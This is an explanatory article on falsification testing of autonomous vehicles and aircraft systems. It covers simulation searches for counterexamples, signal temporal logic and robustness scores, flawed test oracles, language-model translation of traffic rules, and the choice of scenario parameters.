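# Finding failures in autonomous systems: falsification in simulation, what it misses, and what real-world failure logs add

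## What falsification is and what it can show

Falsification is a kind of automated testing for machines that act without a human at the controls, such as self-driving cars, drones, aircraft controllers and robots. A tester writes down what the machine must or must not do, then has a program search a simulator for conditions under which the machine breaks that rule. Falsification is one branch of failure mining, the systematic collection of a system's failures; the other branch uses records of machines in use. Testers use simulation because an unfinished car is dangerous to test among people, and a nearly finished one may fail so rarely that waiting for failures on the road is impractical.

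### One search and its parts

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in one situation, where a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway, and then walks on. They varied the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A program drew values at random from these ranges, simulated each combination, and tracked the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. A test failed if that distance fell to 2.5 metres or less, which happened in 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests. In one failing test, the pedestrian started walking after 10.54 seconds, walked 4.50 metres and hesitated for 2.67 seconds,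 and the distance fell to 2.23 metres.

The system under test was Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The environment was everything around it in the simulated world, including the road surface and the pedestrian. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester may vary. Here it was the pedestrian's timing, while other studies vary wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers. A scenario is a type of situation with some values left open, such as this junction with its three, and filling them in gives a concrete test. The parameter space is the set of all permitted combinations of those values. The simulator computed what the car's sensors would pick up and how the car would move. A run is one complete simulation. The requirement was the 2.5-metre rule, and a counterexample is a combination of values that fails the requirement, together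 with its run.

Whether a run counts as a failure depends on how the requirement is written. The front bumper of the test car is 2.1 metres from its centre and the side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 2.23 metres from the centre may be touching the bumper or standing about a metre clear of the door. Both cases break the rule. A run can also satisfy a requirement even though the car exceeds the speed limit soon after the period it covers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. Constant full throttle brings it to 120.2 at the twentieth second, which is a counterexample. With a different throttle pattern, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly afterwards, so the run counts as a success.

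### Three tasks

Finding some failure is the least that a tester might want. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate it from two more demanding tasks. ("Cyber-physical" means that software and physical machinery interact over time.) In their notation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the run that results from it, and $\psi$ is the requirement. Writing $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ means that the run breaks the requirement. Falsification is then the task of finding

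$$\mathbf{x} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

Any such $\mathbf{x}$ will do, however contrived. That is often enough for debugging, but a crash that depends on a freak series of coincidences deserves less of an engineer's time than one that takes a moment's hesitation. Most-likely failure analysis therefore adds a probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$, built from expert judgement or from data, of how often each sequence of disturbances occurs in the real environment. The task becomes

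$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi ,$$

that is, among all the disturbances that lead to failure, find the one with the highest probability. The result is still a single run. A regulator who must decide whether to allow the machine on the road needs a number instead, and failure probability estimation supplies it:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\left[ \mathbb{1}\{ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi \} \right].$$

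The term in braces equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its average over disturbances drawn from $p$ is the probability of failure.

The answers to both of the harder tasks are only as accurate as $p$. Fremont and colleagues sampled at random, so their 2% is also a rough estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$, but only for pedestrians whose timing is spread evenly over ranges the researchers picked. Nothing in the experiment ties that spread to how people cross roads, so the figure doesn't show how often Apollo would endanger a real pedestrian. The even spread also means that the second task has no single answer at this junction, because all failing combinations are equally likely.

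### Why testers settle for less than proof

Formal verification means trying to prove, from a mathematical model of the system, that no permitted disturbance leads to a failure. Where it works, it is better than testing. Corso and colleagues note that its main forms, model checking and automated theorem proving, can find a failure if one exists and prove that there is none otherwise.

A proof has to cover every possible execution, and a car in traffic has a great many. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) point out in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that model checking is undecidable in most cases for machines whose state varies continuously, as position and speed do, so no algorithm can settle every instance. Learned components, such as the deep neural networks Apollo uses to pick out obstacles in its laser-scanner data, make proof harder still. Researchers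 have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for that.

So testers treat such systems as black boxes. A black-box method feeds in disturbances and observes the output, while a white-box method analyses the system's internals. The search at the junction counts as black-box because it made no use of Apollo's source code, even though that code is public. Grey-box methods use some partial knowledge of the design. Corso and colleagues describe one in which the tester replaces the car's perception network with an idealised one that is always right, then with one that performs badly. The tester then concentrates on the situations that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second, because perception errors can matter there.

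### What a counterexample proves, and what an empty search does not

One run in which the car comes too close refutes the claim that it never does, because the requirement forbids an event. Corso and colleagues call such requirements safety properties and contrast them with liveness properties, which require some good event to happen eventually. A finite run cannot refute a liveness property, since the event might still happen later.

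A counterexample refutes a claim about the simulated system. The fault may lie in the driving software, a crude model of the car's sensors, a badly written requirement, or a disturbance that no real road would produce. A search that controls the other cars can cause a crash by making one of them break traffic laws, so some testers add a penalty to discourage this. A person still has to examine each counterexample and decide what is at fault.

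A search that finds no failure is far weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. About one in fifty random tests at the junction failed, so a tester who stopped after 50 would have had a 36% chance of seeing no failure. Rarer failures need correspondingly more tests. No number of tests would have revealed a failure outside the parameter space. The pedestrian walked in a straight line at one metre per second in all 1,294 tests, so the results don't show whether the system would fail if the pedestrian were a running child.

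Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with more sampling, and that testers consider it safe when they have found no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. That verdict depends mostly on what counts as adequate. In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, Anthony Corso, the survey's first author, listed as an open question how sure testers can be that a system is safe when they have found no failure.

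### Failed runs, failure modes and causes

A counterexample is a single failed run, and an engineer can do little with it before knowing its cause, meaning what went wrong inside the system. A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure with a common cause. The junction study gives a reason to be cautious about treating counterexamples with similar parameter values as one failure mode.

Fremont and colleagues tested two of their failing combinations on a track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, then replayed the car's data to work out why it had behaved unsafely. With the 10.54-second start, one run ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run with the same settings, planning was probably at fault, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the dummy and overtaking it. With an 11.53-second start, the same switching appeared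 in two runs, and in a third Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, making it safe to move forward. These diagnoses are the researchers' hypotheses and cover only a few runs, but they attribute unsafe behavior under the same settings to different causes, and the switching occurred with both start times.

People, not the search, made those diagnoses. That fits a complaint by Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, that falsification typically tunes a set of parameters chosen in advance and leaves the underlying causes to manual inspection. They were arguing for a rival approach that sorts recorded failures automatically, but simulation researchers have conceded much the same. According to the abstract of the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, black-box sampling yields example failures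 without a high-level description of them. The thesis proposes generating descriptions automatically, as logical formulas over the disturbances.

A formula over disturbances is still some way from an explanation. Consider two descriptions of trouble at the junction:

- The car collides when the pedestrian starts between 10 and 12 seconds.
- The car does not recognise that a hesitating pedestrian may continue.

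The first identifies a region of the parameter space. The second is a semantic failure mode, which describes what the situation means and why the system erred. Gupta and colleagues give a driving example, "Rear-End Collisions: Insufficient Following Distance", which names an outcome and the reason for it.

Anyone with the simulator can check the numerical description by running more tests inside the slice, and an engineer needs those exact numbers to reproduce the fault. But they don't apply at another junction, where the car arrives after a different delay. The semantic description carries over to other junctions, and perhaps to a cyclist who pauses before pulling out. Unlike the list of failing values, though, it is an interpretation and may name the wrong cause. If Apollo failed because it lost sight of the pedestrian, retraining it on hesitant pedestrians would not fix the fault.

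### Origins

The method grew out of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. Such a statement is ordinarily either true or false of a given run. Fainekos and Pappas replaced this true-or-false result with a number, robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement. To show why this was needed, they compared two signals under the rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals obey the rule, but one barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail.

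Robustness in this sense measures how much disturbance a correct run can tolerate. Falsification tools search for inputs that lower it, because lower values are closer to failure. *S-TaLiRo* (2011), by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, presents a toolbox that does this in Matlab, an engineering environment that industry uses widely to design control software. A sampler proposes inputs, the simulator runs them, and the robustness of the result guides the next proposal. In a demonstration on a model of ten rooms sharing four heaters, the toolbox found starting temperatures and an input signal that made a room colder than its permitted minimum. Breach, a second Matlab toolbox, dates from 2010 and could at first compute robustness but not falsify requirements on arbitrary models in Simulink, Matlab's modelling tool. Verimag, the French laboratory whose site hosts Breach, now lists falsification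 among the toolbox's functions. In 2020 Corso and colleagues described both toolboxes as benchmark standards. An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has compared tools of this kind on shared problems since 2017.

In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing, a search for likely failures, to airborne collision avoidance. They went on to test ACAS X, the next-generation system that advises pilots on how to avoid another plane. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which the survey defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. According to the Stanford AI Lab article, they had no access to the simulator's internal state and could influence events only through the seed of its random number generator. Black-box testing this strict suits a manufacturer that wants outside testing without revealing a design.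 By 2018 researchers were also applying adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars, and aircraft and cars became its main applications.

*Algorithms for Validation* (2026), a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure probability estimation and formal methods. Falsification tools are still changing. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose the next input, and on 14 of 21 requirements from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, their method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools to find a counterexample.

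## Writing a requirement that a search can follow

A search needs a requirement that a program can check after every run. It also helps if the check yields a number, so that the program can distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one. Formal languages can express less than English, but Corso and colleagues note that they are less ambiguous and let a computer evaluate runs efficiently. Testers mostly use signal temporal logic (STL) for machines with continuously varying quantities, such as speed and position.

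### Signal temporal logic

A signal is a quantity that varies during a run, such as a car's speed. The smallest STL formula is an atomic condition, which compares a signal, or a value calculated from several signals, with a constant: $v < 120$. "Not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$) combine conditions, and three operators bring in time:

- $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$.
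- $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments from $a$ to $b$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("until"): $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before it.

The window $[a,b]$ counts from the moment at which the formula applies, which matters when one operator stands inside another. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the formulas that tools in the annual falsification competition try to break. One is the speed limit from the previous section, $\Box_{[0,20]}(v < 120)$. Another concerns five simulated cars, with $y_4$ and $y_5$ the positions of the last two:

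$$\Box_{[0,70]}\,\Diamond_{[0,30]}\,(y_5 - y_4 \ge 15)$$

In English, for every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between these two cars must be at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds. The gap may fall below 15 repeatedly, but never for more than 30 seconds at a time. The outer window ends at 70 because the simulation lasts 100 seconds and the last inner window needs 30 of them. Swapping the operators, to $\Diamond_{[0,30]}\,\Box_{[0,70]}$, gives a much stricter rule, under which the gap must stay at 15 or more for 70 seconds without a break.

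In the other direction, take the sentence "if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for the first 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4". With $\omega$ for engine speed, it becomes

$$(\Box_{[0,30]}\;\omega < 3000) \rightarrow (\Box_{[0,4]}\; v < 35).$$

The arrow is shorthand: "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

"The car stands still until the pedestrian is clear" takes more work. One version is $(v < 0.1)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,60]}\;(d > 3)$, with $v$ in metres per second and $d$ the pedestrian's distance in metres. The English sentence contains no numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to decide how slow counts as still, how far counts as clear, and how long the pedestrian may take.

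### Robustness, worked by hand

Robustness, the number that measures how far a run is from breaking its requirement, builds up from the atomic conditions. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition. With $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ at time $t$, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
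\rho(f(x) > c,\; t) &= f(x(t)) - c \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\; t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big) \\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t') \\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t') \\
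\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\, \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" fails as soon as either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two. An "or" needs only one part to hold, so its margin is the larger. "Always" works like an "and" over all the moments in the window, and "eventually" works like an "or". A positive result means the run satisfies the formula, a negative result means the run breaks it, and zero could mean either.

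Corso and colleagues write the rule against near mid-air collisions as follows, with $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the horizontal and vertical separation in feet:

$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100)$$

The two atomic margins are $500 - d_h$ and $100 - d_v$. The "and" takes the smaller, and the "not" flips its sign, which gives the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. Suppose a simulator records the two aircraft at three moments:

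| Separation (horizontal, vertical) | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ft, 40 ft | 400 | −60 | 400 |
| 480 ft, 130 ft | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| 450 ft, 105 ft | −50 | 5 | 5 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, so the run passes by 5 feet. If the aircraft then move to 450 and 90 feet, the new values are −50 and −10. The larger is −10, so the run fails by 10 feet.

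This kind of robustness measures distance but not time. A car that must reach its goal within 100 seconds may score the same whether it arrives after 50 seconds or 99. Zhang and colleagues mention other versions that measure how far ahead of the deadline the required event occurs.

### Where the number misleads a search

The aircraft example already treats a foot of height and a foot of horizontal distance as equal, although the limits differ by a factor of five. The problem is worse when signals have different units. A signal with large values can then hide changes in one with small values, which is called the scale problem. Zhang and colleagues use the rule that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute, the car must be moving faster than 20. The rule's robustness at each moment is the larger of $4000 - \omega$ and $v - 20$. With the engine at 3,000 and the car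 at 60, the two terms are 1,000 and 40, so the robustness is 1,000. Slowing the car to 25 would bring it much closer to breaking the rule, but the robustness would stay at 1,000.

The choice of unit can decide whether a search succeeds. Zhang and colleagues multiplied one output of a model by various powers of ten and adjusted the requirement to keep its meaning the same. On some requirements, Breach, the Matlab toolbox, went from succeeding in all 30 attempts to succeeding in none.

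The simplest remedy is to normalise, which means dividing each margin by a typical size for that quantity. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for every atomic condition. Normalising doesn't change a margin's sign, so the verdict stays the same. Dividing the aircraft margins by 500 and 100 gives the final point of the example a score of −0.1 on both, because each separation is 10% under its limit. But the tester has to know how large each signal gets, and Corso and colleagues point out that this may not be known in advance.

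Another remedy is to avoid comparing the two margins. Zhang and colleagues treat the two halves of a formula like two slot machines with unknown payouts. Their program picks one half, tries to lower its robustness for a while, and rewards that choice according to the fraction by which robustness fell from its starting value. The units cancel out, so lowering the margin from 2,000 to 1,500 revolutions earns 0.25 and lowering the speed margin from 40 to 10 earns 0.75.

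ForeSee, one of the competition tools that Khandait and colleagues describe, extends the idea to formulas with many nested parts. It represents the formula as a tree with the atomic conditions at the ends of the branches. It follows one branch at a time, calculating a number only along that branch and treating every other part as true or false. In the engine rule, if ForeSee follows the condition on $v$, it ignores all moments when engine speed is at or below 4,000, since the rule holds then anyway, and minimises $v - 20$ over the rest. A tree search finds which branch gives the most progress. If engine speed never passes 4,000, no moments remain and that branch gives no guidance, so the search has to raise engine speed above 4,000 first.

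Robustness is also not smooth, because minimum and maximum discard most of the run. In the aircraft example only the 105 feet at the third moment affects the result. Changing the horizontal separation at the first moment by 100 feet changes nothing, so a search that makes small adjustments gets no hint from it. Corso and colleagues cite smooth approximations as a remedy. A common one replaces the minimum of values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with

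$$-\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_{i} e^{-k a_i},$$

where a larger $k$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. With $k = 0.1$, the values 400, 30 and 5 give 4.2 instead of 5, and now every moment contributes a little. The price is that the sign can be wrong. Three moments that each pass by 5 give −6, so a tester has to confirm any apparent failure with the exact formula.

A high score can also mean that a run tested nothing. Under the rule about the engine staying below 3,000, a run in which the engine peaks at 4,500 scores 1,500 however fast the car went in its first 4 seconds. The "if" part was false, so the run satisfies the rule vacuously. Zhang and colleagues say that most requirements in industry have this form, a trigger followed by a countermeasure, so the problem is hard to avoid. Time windows can also make a run pass vacuously. Under the definition Zeng and colleagues use, an "always"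 whose window starts after the run ends is true, with infinite robustness. Counting how many runs contained the trigger would expose both cases.

### When the verdict itself is wrong

A formula may guide a search well and still classify runs incorrectly. The test oracle is whatever determines whether a run counts as a failure, including the formula, its thresholds and the program that evaluates it.

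Thresholds cause false alarms. The 2.5-metre rule in the junction study, for example, measures from the car's centre, so it flags a pedestrian standing clear of the door. A threshold low enough to avoid this would miss a pedestrian touching the front bumper, so it is better to measure from the car's outline.

The evaluating program can introduce its own errors. The ARCH-COMP organisers recheck reported counterexamples with a separate program, and Khandait and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement. One tool, FalCAuN, checks signals only at separate points in time, so it can report that a required event never happened when it happened between two of them. In the other case, the rules required throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO used values just under the limit, but the export file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them.

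A more serious error occurs when the oracle takes its expected value from the system it is testing. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern over a fixed point, and a test checked that the pattern's width was within 6% of the expected width. Canedo planted a fault that lowered the holding speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the turns by 24%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrank too. No search over inputs can expose such a fault, because the expected and measured values always agree.

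Canedo measured the effect by planting 46 small faults in the holding-pattern code. The automatically generated tests caught 12. After Canedo tied their expected values to published flight procedures, without changing the simulator, they caught 21. In the reverse experiment, Canedo changed a sound test elsewhere to take its expected value from the code. The tests there had caught 18 of 19 planted faults, and after the change they missed 4 of those 18. Checks for vacuous satisfaction don't detect this error, because the comparison does run and could in principle come out false. The evidence comes from one simulator and one author, but the interventions in both directions make the cause fairly clear. The same error can affect an STL formula that compares a signal with a reference calculated inside the model, but not one that uses a fixed constant. Canedo suspects that some ARCH-COMP requirements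 on fuel control are exposed to it, but hasn't tested them.

Finally, a requirement may not cover what went wrong. In the same simulator, an aircraft flew a perfectly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. All the tests passed, because they checked the order of the turns and straight legs but not the aircraft's position. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of similar failures in cars, including a Waymo taxi that blocked a road and hindered emergency crews, and a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside an intersection and caused long queues. A stationary car can keep a safe distance from everyone, so a requirement that covers only collisions would give it a good score.

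### Formulas from traffic law and from language models

Traffic law covers many of these collision-free errors, and researchers have translated parts of it into STL by hand. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives an example which, slightly simplified, reads

$$\Box\big((\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,100]}\,\text{moving}\big).$$

Whenever the light turns green and nothing is in the way, the car must set off within 100 time units. A robotaxi that sat through the green light would break this rule even if it hit nothing.

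Such translation takes expert labour and has to be redone when the law changes, so several groups have tried language models. Legal text is difficult because it leaves out what every driver knows. A German rule forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line, and the reader has to know that the line separates opposing traffic. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules that German courts had derived from that road marking into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model got 60% right when it translated them directly, and 75% when the prompt made it first spell out the unstated facts and describe the scene. The example translations contain no time windows, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would handle that part of STL. For metric temporal logic, a close relative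 of STL, the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports 73% accuracy for an earlier system built on GPT-4.

Before translating a rule, someone has to decide where it applies. Jian and colleagues used a small language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to types of situation. The model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For instance, it often matched provisions that only mentioned traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks. Such errors would make an oracle flag lawful driving. When they gave the model a short prompt for each situation type, made of trained numbers instead of words, 76% of its proposed matches were correct.

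Error rates for translation into STL itself are high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and then English instructions to translate. It got 42% wrong when the correct formula had at most two atomic conditions, and 55% wrong when the formula had four or more. Even when its repeated attempts agreed, 37.5% of the translations were wrong. These figures probably overstate how often it misunderstood the English. A smaller model trained on the same benchmark errs about 2% of the time, which suggests that GPT-5.2 often missed the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator can match them all.

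The errors follow a pattern. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five ambiguous sentences, and 11 of its 14 formulas matched a legitimate reading. The main mistake was attaching a condition to the wrong time window, similar to swapping "always" and "eventually" in the rule about the gap between cars. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which used a simpler logic without numerical time windows, found that models do well when a sentence has a clear trigger, response and time span. They do worse on permissions and exclusions, even in short sentences, and traffic law contains many of both.

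Automatic checks catch some errors in requirements. Zeng and colleagues use a language model to draft STL descriptions of dangerous traffic situations, and a program sends back any draft that breaks the rules on which vehicle each clause may control. The method produced at least one valid situation for 11 of 16 standard pre-crash types. Such a check can't detect a well-formed formula that doesn't mean what its author intended.

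Wang and colleagues address that problem by scoring each formula on how closely its translation back into English matches the original instruction and how well repeated attempts at translating the instruction agree. Their program accepts a formula only if the combined score meets a cut-off, and otherwise leaves it to a person. They set the cut-off so that, on average, the program accepts a wrong formula for at most 10% of all instructions. With that cut-off, it accepted 35% of the STL translations. Because the 10% is a share of all instructions, up to about 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

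## Choosing which conditions the simulator varies

A search can only try conditions that someone has turned into numbers. Testers start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as motorways in daylight. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divided the route from there to a runnable test into three levels, and most later work uses their terms:

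- A functional scenario is a description in words: a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lane a width, and each vehicle has a position along the lane.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Only this level can run in a simulator.

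The junction with the hesitating pedestrian was a logical scenario with three parameters, and the 10.54-second start belonged to one of its concrete scenarios.

A logical scenario may also include a probability distribution over each parameter's range and conditions that link parameters. For example, if a car follows a truck, the truck's position must be greater than the car's. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners overlooked such conditions, so the industry's standard format for logical scenarios doesn't include them. Without them, a search wastes runs on contradictory scenarios, such as a car "following" a truck that is behind it.

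*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the conditions a tester can vary into five layers: the road, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users, and weather and light. Most of the 32 methods it reviews vary the other road users, and many vary nothing else.

### Writing a scenario as a program

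In a cut-in, another car moves into the tested car's lane a short distance ahead. Here is a version with five parameters, in pseudo-code:

```
scenario cut_in:
    own_speed   = random from 20 to 35 m/s
    other_speed = random from 15 to 30 m/s
    gap         = random from 5 to 60 m
    change_time = random from 2 to 6 s
    braking     = random from 0 to 4 m/s²
    require other_speed < own_speed

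    tested car drives in the right lane at own_speed
    other car drives in the left lane, gap ahead, at other_speed
    other car moves into the right lane over change_time
    other car then brakes at the rate braking
```

The "require" line discards any draw in which the other car isn't slower. With these ranges that is 22% of draws.

This style comes from Scenic, a programming language in which a few lines of code define a probability distribution over scenes and how road users behave. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 12 cars placed at random, where some face sideways and others overlap. To prevent this, the language has default rules. A car sits on a road and faces along it unless the tester specifies otherwise, and no two objects may intersect. The tester can add hard requirements, which every scene must meet, and soft ones, which must hold with at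 least a stated probability. Scenic can also add random noise to a known failure to quickly explore similar scenes.

Scenic can randomise behaviour too. In one of the paper's examples, a car brakes whenever a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. Scenic draws the threshold once per run, between 4 and 7 metres, but draws a new braking strength at every time step. A tester can also let VerifAI set selected parameters. VerifAI is a falsification tool that can use the results of earlier runs to pick the next values. The junction study of Apollo used Scenic and VerifAI together.

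OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard, consists of two very different languages. The XML version describes step by step what each vehicle does. It began as a format for concrete scenarios and later gained parameter ranges. The newer version, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is declarative, so the tester states what must be true of the situation and a tool works out how to bring it about. For an overtake, the tester might specify that car 1 starts 10 to 20 metres behind car 2 in the same lane, is to its left at the end of the next stage, and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane.

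The standard doesn't define how to turn such a description into a simulation. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present RoadLogic, which they believe is the first open-source tool that does this. It converts the description into a sequence of conditions, and a logic solver looks for a rough plan that meets them on a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner, the kind of software that steers a self-driving car, turns the plan into drivable paths. Finally, a monitor checks the finished run against the original description and rejects it if it doesn't match.

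The researchers generated ten runs for each of seven descriptions. All 70 runs matched their descriptions, and most took only minutes to generate. But the runs for any one description were very alike, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. Drawing distances and other parameters at random before solving gave much more variety, but some attempts timed out and some runs didn't match.

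A simulation run can match the description of a scenario without being the scenario the researchers intended. In one run that met the overtake description, car 2 changed lanes during the manoeuvre and ended up behind car 1 in the leftmost lane. The description allowed this, so the researchers had to add that car 2 keeps its lane.

Ranges are easier to sample than declarative descriptions, which state constraints a scenario must satisfy. According to Neurohr and colleagues, drawing thousands of concrete scenarios from ranges usually takes seconds, while solving constraints is harder and, for some logics, undecidable. But a single constraint can cover possibilities that a tester would otherwise have to list as parameters, and a program can use it to check whether a recorded drive contains the situation it describes.

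### How quickly the space grows

Trying every combination of ten values for each of the five cut-in parameters takes 100,000 runs. At 30 seconds per run, one computer would need 35 days. With ten parameters, the total is ten billion runs, or about 9,500 years. If one of those ten can change every tenth of a second during a ten-second run, it becomes 100 separate numbers, and the total rises to $10^9 \times 10^{100} = 10^{109}$ runs.

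Nobody runs such a grid in full, and a coarse one can miss failures. Ten evenly spaced values for the cut-in gap are about six metres apart, so a failure confined to a two-metre band could fall between them. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it included.

Testers usually use control points to reduce the number of values needed to describe a signal that varies over time. They fix a few moments in the run, the search picks a value for each, and a simple rule fills in the rest, either by holding each value until the next point or by joining the points with a line or curve. In the five-car model from the ARCH-COMP competition, the inputs are the throttle and brake of the first car. The simulation lasts 100 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so setting both inputs at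 every step would take 20,000 numbers. Setting them every five seconds takes 40. FalCAuN goes further and allows only full throttle or none and full brake or none, which still leaves over a trillion combinations. With values set five seconds apart, the search can't try a half-second tap on the brake.

ARCH-COMP runs many of its problems in two versions. In the constrained version, the organisers fix the form of the input, including how often it may jump. In the free version, each team chooses its own form within the permitted range of values, provided that the choice doesn't draw on knowledge of where the failures are. Constraining the input leaves a smaller space, which is easier to search only if enough of the failing inputs remain in it. In the results that Khandait and colleagues report for purely random sampling, the constraints made one requirement easier to break and another harder.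 The first says that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. With free inputs, random sampling broke it in only 1 of 10 attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. With constrained inputs, it succeeded in all 10, after about 20 simulations on average. For the same rule about second gear, it needed an average of 4 simulations with free inputs and 74 with constrained ones.

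### What too few parameters leave out

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, includes a cut-in scenario. Its main parameters are the distance between the cars, their forward speeds, and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. The scenario assumes that the car cutting in keeps a constant forward speed, so it excludes cases where that car cuts in and then brakes.

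De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested whether such simplifications matter. They took 362 cut-ins from drone video of German motorways and simulated each at ten starting distances, with four driver models in place of the tested system. They then reduced the same cut-ins to parameters in seven ways and simulated them again. A run that failed with the recorded movement but passed with the simplified one was a missed failure, and the reverse was a false alarm. The choice of parameters changed the outcomes significantly, but the size of the effect depended on the driver model and on what counted as a failure, so a set of parameters that works for one system may be wrong for another.

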